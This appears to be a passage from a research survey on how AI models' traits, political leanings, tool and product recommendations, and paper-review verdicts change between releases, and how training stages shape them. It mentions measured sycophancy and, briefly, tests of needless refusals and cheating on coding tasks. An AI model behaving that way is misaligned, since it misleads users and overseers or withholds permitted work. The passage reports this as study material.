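| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | point | 4 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 Fast | point | 4 of 6 |

After a major update, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. To see whether chance could explain this, Bosnjakovic used a sign test, which ignores the size of each difference and counts only its direction. If updates had no effect, each comparison would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 26 or more heads in 30 tosses is

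$$\sum_{k=26}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.00003$$

This figure counts only results in which the newer models score lower. Also counting equally lopsided results in which they score higher doubles it to 0.00006.

The test assumes that the 30 comparisons are independent, but they aren't. They come from only four pairs of models, and several of the traits are forms of sycophancy, so a change in training that reduced one would probably reduce the others. Counting each pair of models as a single coin toss would give four heads out of four, which has a 1 in 16 probability of happening by chance. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between that figure and the test's result.

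Some of the differences are also tiny. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.22 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on deference to authority, but only 0.04 to 0.06 points lower on false balance, deference to users' beliefs and defensiveness about AI consciousness. A sign test counts all these drops equally. Each model took each test only once, so how much the scores would vary on a repeat is unknown.

Size may affect the Claude comparison, because Anthropic's Haiku models are smaller than its Sonnet models. The other three pairs compare models from similar positions in their developers' ranges. Without the Claude pair, the count is 19 of 22, with a probability of about 0.0004 if the comparisons were independent, so the difference in size doesn't explain the overall pattern. The step from Haiku 4.5 to the much larger Opus 4.6 gave 4 of 8. Either size has little effect on these traits in Claude models, or the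 effects of size and newer training cancelled out.

In other families, size seems to matter more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 on deference to authority, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.69. A firm that moved from a large model to a newer but much smaller one could therefore get a more sycophantic assistant, even if models of each size were becoming less sycophantic.

Bosnjakovic concludes that the improvement comes with major versions and not with point releases. The newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons between major versions, but in only 12 of 22 between point releases. This contrast is suggestive but fragile, because it depends on how developers number their releases, and they can call a large change "5.2" or a modest one "6". For example, Grok's major update and its point release had the same result, 4 of 6, and they count on opposite sides of the argument only because of their names.

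These faults thus probably decreased between generations. Bosnjakovic also argues that the order of the developers persisted. Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest average on 13 of the 14 traits, and Meta had the highest on 10. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.527, equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.49 between the developers' orders on any two traits.

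However, this agreement is across traits. It doesn't show that the order of the developers was the same in 2025 as in 2026, because each developer's average pools its older and newer models. Meta's position also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, without which Meta moves from fifth place to third on two of the traits. The result does support making a rough first guess about a new model based on who developed it.

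Traits like these are the closest thing in this research to a model's personality. Questionnaires that ask models to describe themselves measure it less reliably. Bosnjakovic cites Tosato and colleagues, who found that personality scores can change with a model's size, its reasoning mode, the order of the questions and the earlier conversation. A difference in any of these could make personality seem to change between two releases. Having models fill blanks in a passage avoids self-description, but Bosnjakovic has not shown that the resulting scores predict what a model does elsewhere.

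### Political leaning

*“Turning right”?* (2025) tested several versions of ChatGPT with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. Across more than 3,000 tests, every version came out on the libertarian left, but newer versions were significantly further to the right than older ones.

With 3,000 tests, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so a significant shift may still be too small for a user to notice. Repeating a questionnaire also doesn't show how much the result depends on its wording, which mattered much more than repetition in Huang's moral dilemmas. If a newer version had learned to answer a few of the statements more cautiously, it would appear to have moved towards the centre even if its other views were unchanged.

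Bosnjakovic's study includes four traits where neither end of the scale is a fault: attitudes to economic inequality, to existing institutions, to the future of humans and AI, and to Donald Trump's conduct as president. Across the three with complete data, the developers did not rank in a consistent order. The average rank correlation between traits was about −0.07, compared with 0.49 for the faults. On Trump's conduct, no two developers differed meaningfully.

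This suggests that knowing a model's developer is less useful for predicting its politics than its sycophancy. One possible reason is that developers all want less sycophancy but have no shared target for opinions about inequality. The evidence is thin, though, because three rankings of five developers could easily look random even if a modest pattern existed.

### Separating size from release order

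*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on models' traits, reports that values change between versions in a model family and that larger models generally match desirable human values more closely. If later versions are mostly larger, both findings could reflect the effect of size. The best attempt to separate the effects of size and version used a much simpler kind of choice.

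Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a cheese, a painter and so on, using 96 prompts and running each one eight times per model. No answer is more correct than another, but 95% of the trees they named were oaks. Parikh scored each model by how unusual its answers were. If the other models give an answer with probability p, that answer scores −log₂ p bits, and a model's score is the average over all its answers. Each extra bit means the other models are, on average, half as likely to give that model's answers.

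Across six major families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek), later releases had a weak tendency to give more conventional answers. The correlation between release order and score was −0.27, which would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But the later releases in a family are often small, fast models, while the earlier ones were flagships. When Parikh compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

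The average also combines families that moved in different directions. Within one size class, the correlation was −0.89 for Gemini's Flash models, −0.70 for Qwen's flagships, −0.60 for Grok and −0.47 for GPT, but +0.40 for Claude's flagships. Without Claude, the correlation is −0.40, but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data and treats that analysis as exploratory. The safest reading is that answers became more conventional in four families, while Claude's did the same for a while and then diverged.

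Claude's scores show how sudden such a turn can be.

| Claude line | Scores in order of release, in bits |
|---|---|
| Opus | 4.5: 1.00; 4.6: 1.14; 4.7: 1.12; 4.8: 1.21; 5: 1.67; 5.5: 1.35 |
| Sonnet | 5: 1.19; 5.5: 1.98 |
| Fable | 5: 1.76; 5.1: 1.30 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, the score changed by at most 0.14 bits per release, but a forecast that Opus 5 would match its predecessor would have been off by about three times that. The scores moved in opposite directions in the releases that followed Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. Neighbouring scores have overlapping uncertainty ranges, so some of the smaller changes may be noise. But the change from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 is larger than the 0.57-bit difference between Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, which Parikh found to be well beyond chance. Sonnet 5.5 was also a point release, which counts against a general rule that only major versions change a model's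 habits.

This score measures how conventional a model's answers are, not their order. A model can become more conventional by switching its favourite cheese from gouda to cheddar, or by choosing cheddar six times out of eight instead of four. Parikh's data on two DeepSeek releases, v3-0324 and v3.2, show both kinds of change. Their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. The newer release also varied its answers far more. It gave the same answer in all eight tries in only 7 categories, compared with 35 for the older release. Eight tries aren't enough to identify the favourite of such a variable model, so chance probably accounts for some of the 40 differences.

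Changes in the test or in the other models probably don't explain these trends. When Parikh retested 41 models after about three months, their pooled answers differed from the earlier ones barely more than two random halves of the same data differ from each other. Reasoning is a more serious complication, since a family could seem to grow more conventional only because its newer models reason more by default. Among 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, the average score was 1.54 bits with the default setting and 2.10 bits without reasoning, a gap as large as most of the differences between releases.

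### Safety and fairness scores

A score can also change a lot when a model's size stays the same. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed three generations of four families of open-weight models. They used five tests of what they call trust, which cover common misconceptions, social bias, toxic language and the refusal of requests. Each test had 200 questions, and every model answered them in three prompt formats. Four families, five tests and two steps between generations give 40 transitions.

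Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points per transition, up or down, so someone who used an old score to predict the next generation's would typically have been wrong by that much. To find out how much of this change could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true accuracy never changed, and those scores differed by 2.2 points on average. The newer model did worse in 47.5% of the transitions, so a forecaster would have had little reason to expect a higher score rather than a lower one.

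The published scores also allow a comparison by family.

| Family | Billions of weights in each generation | Average change in points | Transitions with a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7, 7, 7 | 3.7 | 4 of 10 |
| Gemma | 7, 9, 12 | 8.3 | 5 of 10 |
| Yi | 6, 6, 9 | 8.6 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen | 7, 7, 7 | 11.3 | 7 of 10 |

Growth in model size explains little of the drift in this sample. Across all the families, scores moved by an average of 7.7 points when the size stayed the same and 8.5 points when it grew. Mistral and Qwen both kept the same size throughout, yet Mistral changed the least of all the families and Qwen the most.

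A few large jumps raise the average. The median change was 5.7 points, and four changes of more than 20 points account for a third of the total change. Two of the four occurred between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, where accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 51% to 25% and accuracy on one bias test fell from 65% to 43%.

A change in how the model responds to the prompt might explain part of that fall. One of the three prompt formats encouraged step-by-step reasoning, and the program took the last letter of the reply as the answer, but replies were limited to 64 tokens. If Qwen2.5 reasons at greater length than Qwen2, it would reach the limit more often, and the program would then pick up a stray letter. Comparing the scores for each prompt format would show whether this happened. The decline in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers that Chen and colleagues measured in 2023 similarly resulted from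 how the model followed an instruction.

The families' ranking changed as well as their scores. In nine out of ten cases, a different family led the test after the update, and the average rank correlation between consecutive generations was −0.10, no better than chance. This correlation is very imprecise because there are only four families, but it gives no reason to expect a family that scores well on these tests to keep its lead.

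Fan and colleagues studied models with at most 12 billion weights and used non-standard versions of four of the tests, so the 8-point figure may not apply to larger commercial models. Most of the tests have right answers, so a change in score can reflect ability as much as disposition. The test that most resembles a measure of preference asks a model to choose between two sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. Scores on it changed by 4.5 points on average, the least of the five tests and about twice what noise would produce. Scores on the bias test that asks about people from different social groups changed by 14.6 points on average.

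## Do the tools, products and verdicts that models choose for users carry over?

Many users let a model decide which software to install, which product to buy or whether a piece of work is good enough. Researchers have tested all three kinds of decision by giving successive releases identical requests. Most of the leading software tools kept their lead, but in a simulated shop several bestsellers changed after a single update. A newer model reviewing scientific papers ranked them much as an older one had but accepted far fewer.

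### Software tools in Claude Code

The evidence on software comes from Amplifying's studies of Claude Code. For the first edition, in February 2026, Ong and Vikati wrote 100 requests that don't name a tool, such as "add user authentication", in 20 categories. They tested three Claude models on four small projects: a web application, a Python service, a web page without its own server, and a command-line program. Some categories don't suit every project, which left 270 combinations of request and project. They ran each combination three times, for 810 responses per model. In June, Amplifying ran the same requests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

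Another instance of Claude Code read each response and recorded the main tool, or "custom" if the model wrote the feature itself. The table shows custom code as a percentage of identifiable picks, overall and in five of the categories.

| Model | All categories | Caching | Error monitoring | Forms | Email | Feature flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 32 | 66 |
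| Opus 4.5 | 11.8 | 27 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 64 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13.7 | 33 | 32 | 27 | 17 | 78 |
| Opus 4.8 | 20.5 | 46 | 35 | 59 | 32 | 75 |
| Fable 5 | 21.4 | 57 | 42 | 48 | 34 | 71 |

The overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if three runs of a request were counted as one, the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5 would be about three standard errors. The rise is only partly consistent across categories, although Amplifying says it holds in each one. Caching and error monitoring rose with every model, but email fell and then recovered, and feature flags were mostly custom code from the start.

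The newer models also made an identifiable pick more often. Fable 5 did so in 94% of responses, compared with 83% to 87% for the February models. In more than half of the February responses without a pick, the model asked a question or asked permission to proceed. The higher pick rate doesn't explain the rise in custom code, which also went from 9.5% to 20.1% of all responses, including those without a pick.

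Amplifying argues that the tendency to build belongs to a generation of models, because Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have training data up to the same month and nearly equal shares of custom code. But both models also ran in June, so an update to Claude Code since February could have affected both. (The possible causes within the models are a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 give the cleanest comparison of broad and specific choices. On the 248 requests where both made a pick, they agreed 95% of the time on whether to write the feature or use an existing tool, and 80% of the time on the exact tool. On roughly 12 requests, they disagreed about whether to write the feature. On about 37 others, they agreed on that but picked different tools. For example, Fable 5 nearly always chose Drizzle as the web application's database library, while Opus 4.8 sometimes chose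 Prisma.

The gap between 95% and 80% is less striking than it looks, because models agree by chance more often when there are two possible answers than when there are many. Two models that each independently wrote custom code a fifth of the time would agree on about 67% of requests. Some of the disagreement about tools is also noise. In the February study, all three runs of a request produced the same tool 73% of the time, and exactly two did 25% of the time. At those rates, two single answers by the same model would match about 81% of the time. The comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 used each model's most common answer, which varies less than a single answer, so chance probably explains only part of the 20% disagreement.

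Amplifying concludes that vendors can't influence a model's decision to build, but that they can still get the model to choose their brand over others. The first claim fits the data. The second helps Amplifying sell its private benchmarks, and the study didn't test whether anything a vendor does changes a model's choice.

### Which tools kept their lead

Amplifying also compared the most frequent pick in each category with February's. It left out one category, the layer that connects a program to its data, because the most frequent pick there depends mainly on the mix of projects. The table orders the other 19 by the top pick's share in February.

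| Category | Leader in February | Leader with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated builds and tests | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Deployment | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Feature flags | custom code, 69% | custom code, 71% |
| Styling | Tailwind CSS, 68% | Tailwind CSS, 63% |
| State management | Zustand, 65% | **TanStack Query, 53%** |
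| Error monitoring | Sentry, 63% | Sentry, 47% |
| Email | Resend, 63% | Resend, 52% |
| Testing | Vitest, 59% | Vitest, 59% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Package manager | pnpm, 56% | pnpm, 67% |
| Forms | React Hook Form, 52% | **custom code, 48%** |
| Authentication | custom code, 48% | custom code, 64% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | **custom code, 57%** |
| Database libraries | SQLModel, 35% | **Drizzle, 45%** |
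| File storage | AWS S3, 33% | AWS S3, 30% |
| Background jobs | BullMQ, 26% | **ARQ, 29%** |
| Real-time updates | custom code, 21% | **SSE, 40%** |

The leading choice stayed the same in 13 categories and changed in six. But the February column combines three models, so it doesn't describe any one release. In caching, for example, custom code was already the leading choice of Opus 4.6, the newest of the three, so part of the apparent change between February and Fable 5 had already happened within the February group.

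The shares also combine projects in different programming languages. SQLModel works only with Python and Drizzle only with JavaScript, so one can't replace the other. In the JavaScript project, Drizzle was the most common pick in February and remained so. The real change was in the Python project, where SQLModel lost share to SQLAlchemy, another Python library, which isn't in the table.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 separately in each project avoids both problems. The two editions report enough detail for 54 such comparisons. The leader stayed the same in 37 and changed in 16, and in the remaining one Opus 4.6 had picked two leaders equally often. The leader therefore stayed the same in 69% of comparisons, almost the same as 13 out of 19 (68%). The match is partly a coincidence, because different contests changed.

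| Project | Comparisons | Same leader | Different leader | Earlier tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Python service | 13 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Web page without a server | 17 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Command-line program | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

These counts are rough. Each model gave at most 15 responses per category in a project, from five wordings run three times each. Neither edition reports how many leaders would change if the same model were run on the whole set twice. The automatic labels add more error, since a manual check of 50 responses in February found them about 85% accurate. The leader can also depend on how custom code is counted. In background jobs, Fable 5 wrote custom code six times and picked ARQ five times, so ARQ leads only if different kinds of custom code count separately. The project tables for Fable 5 also separate them, which could affect a few of the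 54 results.

Custom code was the most common choice for feature flags in both editions, but the most common product changed from LaunchDarkly to PostHog. In February, LaunchDarkly got 17 of 80 picks and PostHog got three. With Fable 5, PostHog got 12 of 45 and LaunchDarkly got none. Part of this shift may come from requests for which the earlier models made no identifiable pick, since they made one in only 59% of their feature-flag responses and Fable 5 made one in all of them.

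Models usually still mentioned tools that were no longer their top pick. Fable 5 picked Redis in 21% of caching answers but mentioned it in 96%, and all 16 answers that chose a custom cache named Redis as a later replacement. The model's assessment of Redis may therefore have changed less than its threshold for recommending it for small projects. A developer who accepts the first answer gets the same tool whichever explanation is right.

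The July edition is still the latest Claude study on Amplifying's October 2026 list of publications. The data therefore don't show whether the use of custom code kept rising with Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, or whether the two leaders that Fable 5 picked every time kept their lead.

### Products in a simulated shop

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop for AI agents, with eight real product listings in each of eight categories, including staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. An agent received a screenshot showing two rows of four products and was told to pick one that would suit a typical person. The researchers shuffled the positions for each trial and took a product's market share to be the fraction of trials in which an agent picked it.

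Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official Gemini 2.5 Flash while the researchers were writing up their results. To test the effect of an ordinary model update, they repeated part of the experiment with the same products, prices and descriptions. The bestselling office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the bestselling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and the MROCO mouse pad lost 16.5.

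Chance can't explain shifts of that size. The new version made more than 3,900 choices, or about 490 per category if the researchers divided them evenly. With 490 choices in a category, the standard error of a product's market share is at most 2.3 points. Position bias can't explain the shifts either, because every product had the same chance of appearing in each position.

The bias also changed. Being in the top row lowered a product's odds of selection by about 7% with the Preview version but raised them by about 80% with the official version. In a real shop, where listings stay in one order for longer, this change would have shifted sales even if the model's preferences among the products had stayed the same. However, both versions avoided the first two columns.

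To check their method, Allouah and colleagues repeated another of their experiments on the same models about seven weeks later. They found no statistically significant change in the effects of position, price, ratings or labels for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the preference for the top row grew significantly even though the model's name stayed the same. The method can give stable results when a model hasn't changed, which makes it more likely that the update caused the new bestsellers.

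Models from all three companies tended to prefer products that were cheaper, had higher ratings or carried an "Overall Pick" label, and they were less likely to buy a product marked "Sponsored". The strength of these tendencies varied a lot. An extra 0.1 stars would raise a product's market share from 10% to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20% with GPT-4.1. Two agents that both prefer high ratings can therefore differ in which product they buy most often.

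This agreement is between developers, though, not between releases. For the Preview version, the researchers report only market shares and position effects, so we can't tell whether its response to prices and ratings carried over. The models are from 2025, and Google's Flash line has since reached version 3.8. The experiment shows that an ordinary update can change which products sell best, but one update isn't enough to tell how often this happens. The researchers have published their code and data, so others could repeat the test on current releases.

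### Verdicts on scientific papers

When a model decides whether to accept or reject something, a new release can move its threshold for acceptance. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The models used the conference's review form to list each paper's strengths and weaknesses and rate it from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. Each model also estimated the paper's percentile rank among all submissions, from 0 to 100.

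All the models reviewed the same 24 papers, though Guo excluded a few reviews in which a model seemed to recognise the paper. The table shows five successive Opus releases.

| Model | Votes to accept | Median percentile | Rank correlation with human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | 55 | 0.44 |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | 55 | 0.45 |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | 62 | 0.51 |
| Opus 5 | 17% | 51 | 0.52 |
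| Opus 5.5 | 12% | 45 | 0.43 |

The human reviewers voted to accept 31% of the time. By that standard, Opus 4.6 was much too lenient and Opus 5.5 was too strict, but both ranked the papers about equally well. Someone who checked only the models' correlation with human reviewers would have missed this difference.

Guo confirmed the drop in a preregistered test on a larger random sample. Of 183 papers, Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and no verdicts changed the other way. Two Gemini models differed by a similar amount, with Gemini 3.8 Flash accepting 68% of 60 papers and Gemini 4 Hydrogen accepting 15%. These two may not be equivalent products, so the Opus comparison is better evidence about successive releases.

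Repeating the reviews changed only one verdict for each of the two Opus models. Changing the instructions didn't close the gap between them either.

| Instructions | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | 12% |
| Without the reminder that most papers fail | 95% | 21% |
| With the information that about 30% succeed | 92% | 12% |
| With a one-line system prompt in place of Claude Code's | 57% | 12% |

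Across these tests and a further sample of 57 papers, the gap between the two releases ranged from 43 to 79 points. Replacing Claude Code's system prompt (last row) lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate by 25 points but changed none of Opus 5.5's ratings. A coding program's instructions can thus affect one release strongly and the next hardly at all, which is a reason to take the possible change in Claude Code between February and June seriously when interpreting Amplifying's results.

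The ranking carried over much better than the acceptance rate. On the sample of 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73. On the original papers, two runs of the same model correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. Correcting for this noise between runs raises 0.73 to about 0.81. That figure is approximate because it combines two samples, but it suggests that the releases mostly agree about which papers are better, with some real differences.

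The verdicts changed because Opus 5.5 placed papers at lower percentiles and had a higher threshold for giving a 3. Its median percentile was 10 points lower than Opus 4.6's, and it gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 52nd percentile, compared with about the 42nd for Opus 4.6. These shifts had a large effect because so many papers were near the threshold. Opus 4.6 placed about a third of the papers in the roughly 12-point range between its threshold and its median.

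Guo also tested whether the newer release found more faults or judged the same faults more severely. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from each review and had both models rate the remaining text without seeing the paper. On the sample of 57, the results were:

| Author of the review | Accepted by Opus 4.6 | Accepted by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

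Both models were much harsher on papers when they read reviews by Opus 5.5. After Guo had another model rewrite the reviews in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of those listed by Opus 5.5 and 87% of those listed by Opus 4.6, so the extra criticism wasn't mostly invented.

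However, when the models judged the same review without seeing the paper, Opus 5.5 was more lenient. It was stricter when they could also see the paper. Newer Opus models are therefore stricter when they produce complete reviews, but not at every step of the process. If a firm used the model only to turn written reviews into scores, its acceptance rate could have risen.

The size of the drop also depends on the papers. On 21 papers from the previous year's conference that neither model reported recognising, the drop was only 14 points. This drift was not universal. No generation of OpenAI's models accepted more than 29% of the papers. Guo compared eleven pairs of consecutive generations, and the acceptance rate fell by 25 to 71 points in six of them and changed by at most 12 points in the other five. The rate fell by 38 points in the step to Opus 5 but changed little from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5,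 so the later change would have been a poor guide to the earlier one.

A user can remove much of the drift by setting a quota instead of relying on the model's own threshold. When Guo accepted the top 30% of papers by each release's percentiles, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed on 83% of the verdicts, up from 57%. Each release selected 17 papers, but only about 12 were the same. A fixed quota keeps the number of accepted papers stable, but whether a paper near the cutoff is accepted can still depend on the release.

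### Why close contests flip

The same arithmetic applies to tools and products. In the Bradley–Terry model, and in the version for larger sets of options that Allouah and colleagues used, an AI model picks an option e^d times as often as a rival whose score is d lower. When d is close to zero, a small change in either score can reverse their order.

Suppose that every option's score changes at random between releases, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of s. The lead then changes with a standard deviation of s√2, and the probability that the rival overtakes the leader is

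$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ again turns the result into a probability. With s at 0.5, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration, two options would behave as follows:

| Lead in score | Leader's share of picks | Probability of a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 24% |
| 1 | 73% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | about 0.001% |

The typical change in scores is the same in every row, but the leader is far more likely to change in the first row. With more than two options, the leader is more likely to change because any of the others could overtake it.

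Amplifying's categories broadly fit this pattern. All six leaders with more than 65% of the picks in February kept their lead, while two of the seven with 52% to 65% lost it, as did four of the six with less than half. Nineteen categories are too few to estimate exact probabilities, but leaders with larger shares lost their lead less often, as the formula predicts. A forecast based on the table should therefore account for the size of each lead.

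Comparing only each model's most frequent choice can also exaggerate or hide differences. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 in OpenAI's coding program with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and found that their most frequent choices matched in 7 of 12 categories. Search counts as a mismatch, even though the models chose similarly. GPT-5.3 wrote custom code 31% of the time and used PostgreSQL's built-in search 28% of the time, compared with 35% and 37% for Opus 4.6. Access control counts as a match because both models mostly wrote custom code, but GPT-5.3 did so 55% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 81% of the time.

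The pattern resembles the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The two programs wrote custom code at similar rates, 28% and 33%, but often chose different products. Opus 4.6 picked Bun, which Anthropic owns, in 63% of answers about JavaScript tools, compared with 13% for GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 picked Statsig, which OpenAI owns, in 27% of answers about feature flags, while Opus 4.6 never picked it. As Amplifying acknowledges, the data don't show that ownership caused either gap.

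A tool with a wide lead can also lose it. Zustand had 65% of the picks for state management in February, more than three times as many as the runner-up, but later lost to TanStack Query by 14 picks to 16. It kept its lead in the web application but lost heavily in the web page project. In the web page project, each of the three February models had chosen shadcn/ui for interface components in 77% to 100% of its picks, but Fable 5 chose Mantine all ten times.

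## Why do some preferences persist while others change?

A preference tends to persist if its source stays the same and nothing in the new training works against it. The source could be the text used in pretraining, the answers and rewards used in post-training, the developer's written rules, the model's abilities, or a correction of a particular fault. Experiments on open-weight models show how several of these affect preferences. It is much harder to tell which of them changed a commercial release's preferences, because developers usually change several at once.

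A standard formula shows how an old preference can survive training with rewards. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, start from the ideal case, in which training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr). Here r is the answer's reward, and β sets how strongly training follows the rewards. For two answers A and B, this means

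$$\ln\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} + \beta\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Measured in log-odds, the new preference is the old one plus a term for the difference in reward. Suppose a model picks Redis over a handwritten cache 80% of the time. If both options earn the same reward, it will still pick Redis 80% of the time after training. If the reward term is −1, the figure falls to about 60%. Real training only approximates this, and it can also change preferences between options that the training data never compare.

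### What comes from the training text

Christian and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so it could inherit that model's preferences. The researchers had ten leading reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

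Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "success" and "freedom", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The researchers found the same split in Llama and Gemma models that had only been pretrained. When they trained new reward models on both bases with identical data, the difference persisted.

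This is good evidence that preferences from pretraining can survive later training, and even influence the rewards for other models. But the study compares two companies' models. Successive releases from one company probably share more of their training text, which would help preferences persist, though the study doesn't test this.

A shared base model doesn't guarantee stability either. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model but often gave different answers in the One-Word Census. Parikh points out that the difference must come from the training that followed.

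### What each stage of post-training changes

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives rewards for good ones.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model's stances change during these stages. They started with base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion weights) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). At many points in training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive of the topic, opposed to it or neutral.

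Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early, in a direction that depended on the training examples. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts matched the most common answers in each dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

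Bhatia and colleagues then applied three preference optimisation methods, using popular datasets, and concluded that this stage changes values little or not at all. But some of the shifts they measured were not minimal. SimPO raised support by 18 points on immigration, more than Alpaca had, and by 27 points on climate change. PPO raised support on climate change by 20 points. Preference optimisation did have less effect than WildChat had on neutrality on immigration.

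The researchers' explanation is that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ mainly in style, so r_A − r_B in the formula is close to zero. To test this, they wrote new pairs for 9,453 prompts, with one answer in favour and one against. With these pairs, DPO, the third method, strongly reinforced support for immigration where the model already leaned that way, but only partly moved the model towards opposition. PPO barely changed the model's stance, and SimPO raised support by 15 points, about as much as it did with the ordinary data. The explanation fits DPO well and the other two methods poorly. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening this penalty allowed larger shifts.

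Later work partly supports the emphasis on supervised fine-tuning. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied only this first stage of training to the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored much like the finished models on tests of harmful answers, needless refusals and cheating on coding tasks. The post is informal, and the researchers don't extend the claim to other companies' models.

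Brand recommendations seem to form later. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models to name a brand and, separately, to recommend brands and pick one. The most common answer differed between the two tasks in 26 of 42 categories. For running shoes, the models most often named Nike but picked Brooks. Parikh then examined checkpoints (versions saved during training) of three open-weight models.

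Pretraining had already linked some of the recommended brands to advice. One base model usually continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox, but was more likely to continue "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome. Supervised fine-tuning barely changed the picks. DPO then raised the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one by 11 to 24 points, and reinforcement learning left it there.

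The training data for DPO contained almost no examples of these choices. In the 260,000 pairs for one of the models, the better answer named the recommended brand three times and the worse answer once. Parikh suspects that the models picked up the preferences of the AI judges that had rated the answers. In the one case with a single judge, GPT-4o, DPO moved the model's picks 8 points towards GPT-4o's own favourites. This supports the idea only modestly, because the interval runs from 2 to 14 points and Parikh had to query a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

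Different preferences can form at different training stages, even within one model. When Parikh asked checkpoints of the same three models the one-word questions about trees and cheeses, supervised fine-tuning moved them the most towards the common answers. The method of measurement also affects when a change appears. In the smaller OLMo model, Parikh found the change in brand preference at DPO when reading the model's internal probabilities, but only at reinforcement learning when sampling its answers.

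### How easily later training removes a preference

When a developer wants to remove a preference, the method may matter as much as the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models became more one-sided than their data, but letting them reason before answering reduced this effect.

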